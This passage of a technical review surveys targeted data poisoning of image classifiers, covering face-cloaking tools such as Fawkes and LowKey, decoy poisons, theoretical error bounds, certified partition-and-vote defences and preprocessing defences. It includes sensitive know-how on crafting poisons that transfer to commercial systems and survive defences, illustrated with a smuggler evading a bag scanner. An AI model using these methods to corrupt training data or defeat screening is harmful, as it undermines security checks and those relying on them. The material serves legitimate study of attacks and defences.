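This explains why cloaking can protect a person's other photos even though each cloak is made for a single photo. Shan and colleagues tested a model on unaltered photos it had not seen, and it misidentified all of them when the cloaks had been made with the same feature extractor the model used. Cloaking needs other people in the system for the model to mistake the user for. It protected 68% of photos when the model included only two people, and over 99% when it included more than six.

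Fawkes was less reliable in later tests. Shan and colleagues had uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They reported that, with their strongest cloaks, none of the services recognised the co-author in 32 unaltered photos. Cherepanova and colleagues tested the publicly released Fawkes code at its highest setting on 100 people, with photos of hundreds of others in the gallery. Their own tool, LowKey, pushes each photo's features as far as possible from their original values on four networks at once.

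| Probe photos recognised by | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 nearest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The larger test deserves more weight than the test on one person's photos. The LowKey results are strong evidence that altering a person's gallery photos can affect recognition of nearly all their other photos, even on a commercial system whose design the attacker doesn't know. LowKey users altered all their gallery photos, which made up about nine tenths of the photos of them in the dataset.

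When Cherepanova and colleagues crafted the changes on just one network, another network could still place the right person among the 50 nearest matches for up to 53% of probes. When they crafted the changes on all four networks, the figure was at most 5.5%.

### What one unaltered photo does

Cloaking works only as long as the system has few unaltered photos of the user. In the tests of Shan and colleagues, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training photos were unaltered. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found that even a single unaltered photo could greatly reduce protection. A system that looks for the nearest match can identify the user in a new photo if the unaltered one is closer to it than any photo of another person. The feature extractor was trained to place photos of the same person closer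 together than photos of different people.

A poisoning attack aimed at one photo of another person has the same weakness. The attacker can't remove the correct photos of that person from the gallery, and any of them may be the nearest match for a new probe.

Shan and colleagues tried to use decoys to protect people whose uncloaked photos are also in the training data. The user opens a second account under another identity and fills it with pictures of a different face, altered so that their features match those of the user's real photos. These decoys are clean-label poisons aimed at one person. With one decoy per cloaked photo, protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's training photos were uncloaked. Using two decoys per cloaked photo added another 5.5 percentage points.

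Of the face experiments, this one comes closest to showing that clean-label feature collision can carry over to a person's other photos. Each decoy matched one randomly chosen photo, but together they covered many, like the ten poisons in the gallery example. They also worked alongside the cloaks, which had already moved most of the user's photos away. The experiment doesn't show how well a single decoy would work, or how well decoys would work if the user had cloaked nothing. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes a related approach in which people cooperate to protect one another.

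### The case against cloaking

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no form of photo poisoning can protect users for long, because a user can't change an altered photo once a company has collected it, but the company can choose a new training method at any time. The alteration has to work against every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, which may be decades.

In one of two tested responses to cloaking, a company runs the public cloaking tool on photos of other people and trains its feature extractor to treat the original and altered versions alike. Before this training, the model misidentified 55% to 77% of cloaked users' new photos, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for anyone else.

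In the second, the company waits. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the extractor its makers had used to craft the cloaks. An update in April 2021 worked perfectly against a newer extractor but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey defeated MagFace but not a version of CLIP the researchers had adapted to faces. That model misidentified 16% of LowKey users' photos, compared with about 8% of photos without any attack.

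Users couldn't repair old protection by updating the tool. When all of a user's photos had the new Fawkes cloak, it fooled one model every time. When half had the original cloak instead, the same model made errors on only 6% of the user's new photos. The original cloaks were ineffective, so the system could still match the photos that had them.

The researchers tested one cloaking user at a time on curated photos of celebrities, which may have made the company's task easier. Other choices in the tests favored the users. The photos were already aligned and of a fixed size, so the cloaks did not have to survive an unknown processing step. The researchers also counted only the system's first match, and a police officer looking through 50 candidates would find more cloaked users than their figures imply. They suggest that a tool with a secret random component for each user might resist the first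 response, but nobody had built one, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waits.

Their argument applies less strongly to targeted poisoning, because an attacker who wants to pass one checkpoint needs to fool only one model once, while a person's cloaked photos have to work against many companies for many years. But both the attacker and the person cloaking photos have to commit to their altered photos before the victim trains a model.

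The study also compared how vulnerable face systems are when they use the features in different ways. With a linear layer trained on frozen features, cloaked users went unrecognised in at least 93% of their new photos. When the victim trained the whole network or looked for the nearest match, the figure was 73% to 77%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear layer's lower capacity. These users altered all their photos, so the ranking could be different for a poison aimed at one photo.

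### The test that is missing

No study appears to have crafted a clean-label attack on identity from one photo of a person and then tested it on that person's other photos. The nearest equivalent outside face recognition is Koh and Liang's test on 30 photos of a dog, but they calculated the attack from all 30.

Recent work has mostly studied other questions. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, try to identify which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, activates a compromised network. Their method included the right accessory among its top five guesses 74% of the time. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) proposes a way to detect triggers and neutralize them with noise. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), the attacker hides the features of one chosen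 photo in ordinary pictures of other people's faces, but the system under attack decides whether a face is live or a fake held up to the camera, not whose face it is.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on FaceScrub, the collection used to test both cloaking tools, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 people, or almost 100 each. They could aim a poison at one photo of a person and test it on that person's other photos, while varying how many correctly labeled photos of the person the system has. If the gallery calculation is roughly right, success on the other photos should fall quickly as that number rises, while success on the target photo stays high.

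## Proofs about a single test point, and what they mean for defence

An experiment can test only some of the poisons an attacker might craft, but a proof can cover every poison within a given budget. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) gave an early formal treatment of attacks on one known test point. Later researchers worked out how often such an attacker can succeed. Others calculate, for each test image, how many poisons a particular trained system can withstand.

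### The attack as a game

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the attack as a game with five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of labeled examples, which fixes how often each image and label occurs.
2. Chance draws *n* training examples and one test example from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples.
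4. The learner trains on the altered set without knowing the test example.
5. The attacker wins if the trained model misclassifies the test example.

This attacker is stronger than the ones in most experiments, because the replacements can be any images with any labels. The proofs also assume only two classes, so any mistake gives the attacker the class they want. The theory measures the attacker's chance of winning:

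$$\Pr_{S,\,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ within the budget makes the trained model misclassify } x\big]$$

Here *S* is the clean training set, *S*′ is an altered version of it, and *x* is the test image, with correct label *y*. The choice of *S*′ comes inside the brackets, so the attacker can craft a different set of poisons for every test image. The formula does not measure how training on *S*′ affects the model's prediction on a second image.

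### VC dimension and the attacker's best result

Gao and colleagues proved that if the altered share of the training set shrinks toward zero as the set grows, any family of classifiers that is learnable without an attack stays learnable. For a fixed share, the result depends on how flexible the family is. Theorists measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide three points that aren't in a row in all eight ways but can't divide any four points in all sixteen. Linear classifiers on *m* features have a VC dimension of *m* + 1.

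In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues studied the case where some classifier in the family fits the clean data perfectly. They proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to *d*η, where *d* is the VC dimension. One learner keeps the error below 42*d*η on every distribution. For every learner, the attacker can force an error of at least *d*η/32, or 1% if that is smaller, on some distribution.

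The learner that achieves the upper limit splits the training set into about 7η*n* parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. An attacker who alters η*n* examples can spoil at most a sixth of the classifiers. Each clean part has about 1/(7η) examples, enough for a good learning method to keep its error below 7*d*η. Without an attack, the chance that a sixth or more of the classifiers misclassify the same test point is at most six times this error bound, or 42*d*η. Otherwise, more than two thirds of the votes are correct despite the attack.

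An example shows how the attacker reaches the lower limit. Suppose the family can label 101 points in every combination. One point makes up 90% of the data, and each of the other 100 makes up 0.1%. In a training set of 100,000 examples, each rare point appears about 100 times. With η at 0.2%, the attacker can alter 200 examples, enough to relabel every copy of whichever rare point is the test point. The other points contain no information about its label. A learner that fits the relabelled copies gets the test point wrong every time, and one that ignores them can only guess, which is wrong half the time. The test point is rare 10% of the time, so the error is between 5% and 10%.

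### An attacker who can't wait for the test point

In an older model called "nasty noise", the attacker also sees the training set and alters a share η of it, but must do so before the test point is drawn at random. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the lowest error that a learner with enough data can guarantee against this attacker. The error is 2η if the model gives each image a fixed answer, 1.5η if its answers can be random, and η if the learner also knows how often each unlabeled image occurs. The VC dimension affects only how much training data the learner needs.

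In the example with 100 rare points, a learner might label each point by the majority of its copies. To flip one point, the attacker has to relabel just over half of its roughly 100 copies. With 200 changes, the attacker can flip three points, or perhaps four, which is at most about 0.4% of the data, or 2η. An attacker who chooses the changes after seeing the test point can flip any one of the 100 with the same budget, so 10% of the data is vulnerable. That is about 25 times as much, and in general this factor grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

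A still weaker attacker can't choose which examples to alter. In the "malicious noise" model, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) defines it, each training example has an independent chance η of falling under the attacker's control. Blanc proved that letting the learner randomise its answers in this model halves the best possible error, which is otherwise η/(1 − η).

### When no classifier is perfect

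The results change if even the best classifier makes mistakes on clean data. Chornomaz and colleagues explain this with a coin-tossing example. The learner sees a record of tosses, some altered by the attacker, and has to predict one more toss, whose outcome the attacker already knows.

Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in 10,000 tosses. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who alters 100 tosses, or 1%, can usually reverse the majority. If the attacker does this whenever the majority would have been right, the learner's overall error rises to about 98%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every learner that doesn't use randomness has a weakness of this kind, with an error at least twice that of the best classifier.

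A learner can protect itself by predicting the majority of 100 randomly chosen tosses. On average only one of the 100 is altered, and it can change the prediction only when the count is nearly tied. With this method, the learner is wrong about 58% of the time. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier by about √(*d*η).

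The protection can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers. The learner calculates the probability that its random procedure would answer "heads", then answers "heads" if a single random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. In the example, the attack lowers the probability from 50% to about 42%, so knowing the random number helps the attacker only if that number is between about 0.42 and 0.5.

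### Why the theorems don't predict carry-over

Once an attacker has made a set of poisons aimed at one image, that set is fixed, so Blanc's limit of 2η applies to its total effect on a suitable learner. With a 1% budget, the limit allows errors on 2% of all images. Photographs of one bag probably make up a far smaller share, so the poisons could flip one or all of them without exceeding the limit.

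The lower limits don't show whether poisoning carries over to other images either, because they concern the worst possible distribution. In the proof by Hanneke and colleagues, that distribution consists of points whose labels are unrelated, so relabeling the copies of one rare point need not change the learner's answer on the others. Photographs of one object share features, and whether poisoning carries over between them depends on how a particular network uses those features.

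The limits are also too loose to be useful for the networks in the experiments. The dog-and-fish classifier of Shafahi and colleagues had 2,048 features and 1,801 training images, including one poison, so *d*η is about 1.1. The upper limit of 42*d*η is far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The lower limit is only 1%, although the attack succeeded every time in the experiment.

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) describes a related problem with guarantees that a prediction is correct. If two classifiers in the family both fit the training set perfectly but label a test image differently, the learner can't guarantee either label and has to abstain. A final layer with more weights than training images can usually fit them in many ways, so the learner would have to abstain on most new images. The paper proposes a weaker guarantee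 that accounts for the classifiers' complexity.

Gao and colleagues also tested several kinds of model and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two common ways of preventing overfitting, randomly dropping inputs and penalizing large weights, did not help.

### Guarantees for individual images

Splitting the data and voting also works with ordinary deep networks. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training image to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule based on the sum of its pixel values. They train one network on each part and output the class with the most votes. A poisoned image added to the training set enters only one part, so it can change only one vote.

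Suppose 100 networks vote on a photo, with 70 votes for the top class and 20 for the runner-up. Each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. After 24 changes, the top class still leads by 46 to 44, so 24 inserted poisons can't alter the result, whatever they look like. A 25th could produce a tie. In general, the guaranteed number is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the top two classes, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. This number is called the image's certificate. An edited training image counts as two changes, because it may leave one part and enter another, so the photo in the example is safe from 12 edited images.

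A certificate guarantees that the poisons haven't changed the answer, but the answer may have been wrong to begin with. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) studies the stronger guarantee that the answer is correct.

Certificates for natural images are small. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10, where the last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

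| Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, as accuracy is below 50% |

More networks allow larger certificates in principle, but each network then has less data to learn from. With 50 networks, no certificate can exceed 25 changes, but the attacks on cars edited 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. The vote might still resist such an attack, but the certificate can't guarantee it. Levine and Feizi obtained much larger certificates against attackers who change only labels, but those certificates don't help against clean-label poisoning.

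According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the networks learn from as little data as possible. Later methods mostly change how the data are divided. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists several, including bagging, which trains each network on a random sample and gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how hard each network is to change, instead of assuming that one poisoned example can change it. This gives larger certificates, sometimes with far fewer networks, but only against changed labels.

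*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require many networks. It follows a single training run and calculates limits on where the parameters could end up under any permitted poisoning. If every set of parameters within those limits gives an image the same class, no permitted poisoning can change that class. The limits don't depend on the test image, so a defender could calculate them once and then check every available photo of a person.

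### Two photos of one person

Photos of one person can have very different certificates. Suppose the frontal photo gets the 70-to-20 vote above, while a profile photo gets 46 votes to 38. The profile photo is certified against only three inserted poisons if the runner-up would win a tie. An attacker with ten poisons can't change the frontal photo's classification but may be able to change the profile's.

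To flip the prediction for the frontal photo, an attacker would have to change the votes of at least 25 networks, but the certificates don't show how those networks would then classify the profile photo. Like the guarantees for frozen features, the certificates can rule out carry-over but can't predict it.

Ruoxin Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculated a limit on how many test images a single set of poisons could flip. They used 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker insert a number of poisons equal to 5% of the number of networks, or two to three. At most 1,306 of the 10,000 test images could flip with one set of poisons, compared with up to 1,779 if the attacker could craft new poisons for each image.

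Re-aiming therefore raised the limit by only about a third, far less than the factor of 25 in the earlier example. The calculation assumes that an attacker who poisons a network's training data controls its vote on every image, meaning perfect carry-over within that network. Real poisons affect far fewer images, so re-aiming probably matters more in practice than these two limits suggest.

### Removing the poison from the training images

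A defender can also process every training image before training, to try to destroy the attacker's small pixel changes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of doing this against their strongest attack on unseen views of cars, with a ResNet-18 as the victim's network.

| Processing of the training images | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 91.99% |
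| Gaussian blur | 90.02% | 91.92% |
| Reduced bit depth | 2.48% | 89.28% |
| JPEG compression | 0.07% | 83.60% |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, and reducing the bit depth leaves fewer possible values for each pixel. Both almost eliminated the attack, but compression added 839 errors per 10,000 ordinary images, while reduced bit depth added 271. Reduced bit depth looks like the better choice here, since clean networks without a defense already assigned 1.11% of the car views to the poison class. The blur had almost no effect on the attack or on the number of errors on ordinary images.

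The low success rates in these tests apply to an attacker who doesn't expect the defensive processing. An attacker who does expect it might be able to simulate compression while crafting the poisons, as Geiping and colleagues did with random shifts and mirroring, although rounding pixel values is harder to handle with gradients.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tried two defenses that change the training procedure. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model, stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy. EPIc, a method meant to identify poisons during training, reduced accuracy less, but about 20% of the car's images were still misclassified.

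### Voting over several photos

If a poison works on only some photos of an object, a system could take several and go with the majority. Suppose a poison catches each photo with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then wins a majority of five with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

The table applies this to success rates from the experiments on physical objects.

| Attack | Success on one photo | Success on a majority of five |
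|---|---|---|
| Ten known views of a car, with EPIc | 20% | 6% |
| One known view of a car, frozen features | 33% | 21% |
| Household objects in varied settings | 55% | 59% |
| Ten known views of a car, no defense | 90% | 99% |

Voting helps the defender only if the poison fails on more than half of the photos. Otherwise it makes the attack more reliable.

Nearby views also tend to be misclassified together, as they were in the single-view attacks on cars. If one camera takes five frames as a bag passes by, all five may be misclassified, and a vote across them then adds almost no protection.

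A defender can exploit this clustering by placing cameras around the object. Suppose the poison works only within 60 degrees of the known view on either side, a range of 120 degrees, or a third of the circle. At most two of five cameras spaced 72 degrees apart can fall inside that range, so the poison can't change the majority vote. It would have to work over at least 144 degrees to affect three cameras. An attacker who can photograph the object from all sides could still succeed, as the 90% success rate with ten views suggests.

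A stricter system could require all five photos to look safe before passing a bag. If the photos were independent, a poison that works a third of the time would get through in 0.4% of attempts. But if the network recognised each photo of a harmless bag correctly 92% of the time, the system would stop about a third of harmless bags.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss the attack

Most defenders check a model by measuring its accuracy on a test set, which exposes a poison only if the set contains images that the poison causes the model to misclassify. If photos of the smuggler's bag make up one in a million of the images a scanner takes, a defender would need about three million labeled test images for a 95% chance of including at least one. At 92% accuracy, the model would misclassify about 240,000 of those images for reasons unrelated to the poison, so one more mistake would not stand out.

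An attack that carries over to other photos of the bag is more useful to the attacker but not much easier to detect. One that carries over to the whole class would be easier to detect, because a poison that flipped 90% of the cars in the CIFAR-10 test set would lower overall accuracy by about nine points, whereas the attack on a single car barely changed it. Defenders who can list the likely targets, such as the people on a watch list, would learn more by testing new photos of each one, taken from several angles.
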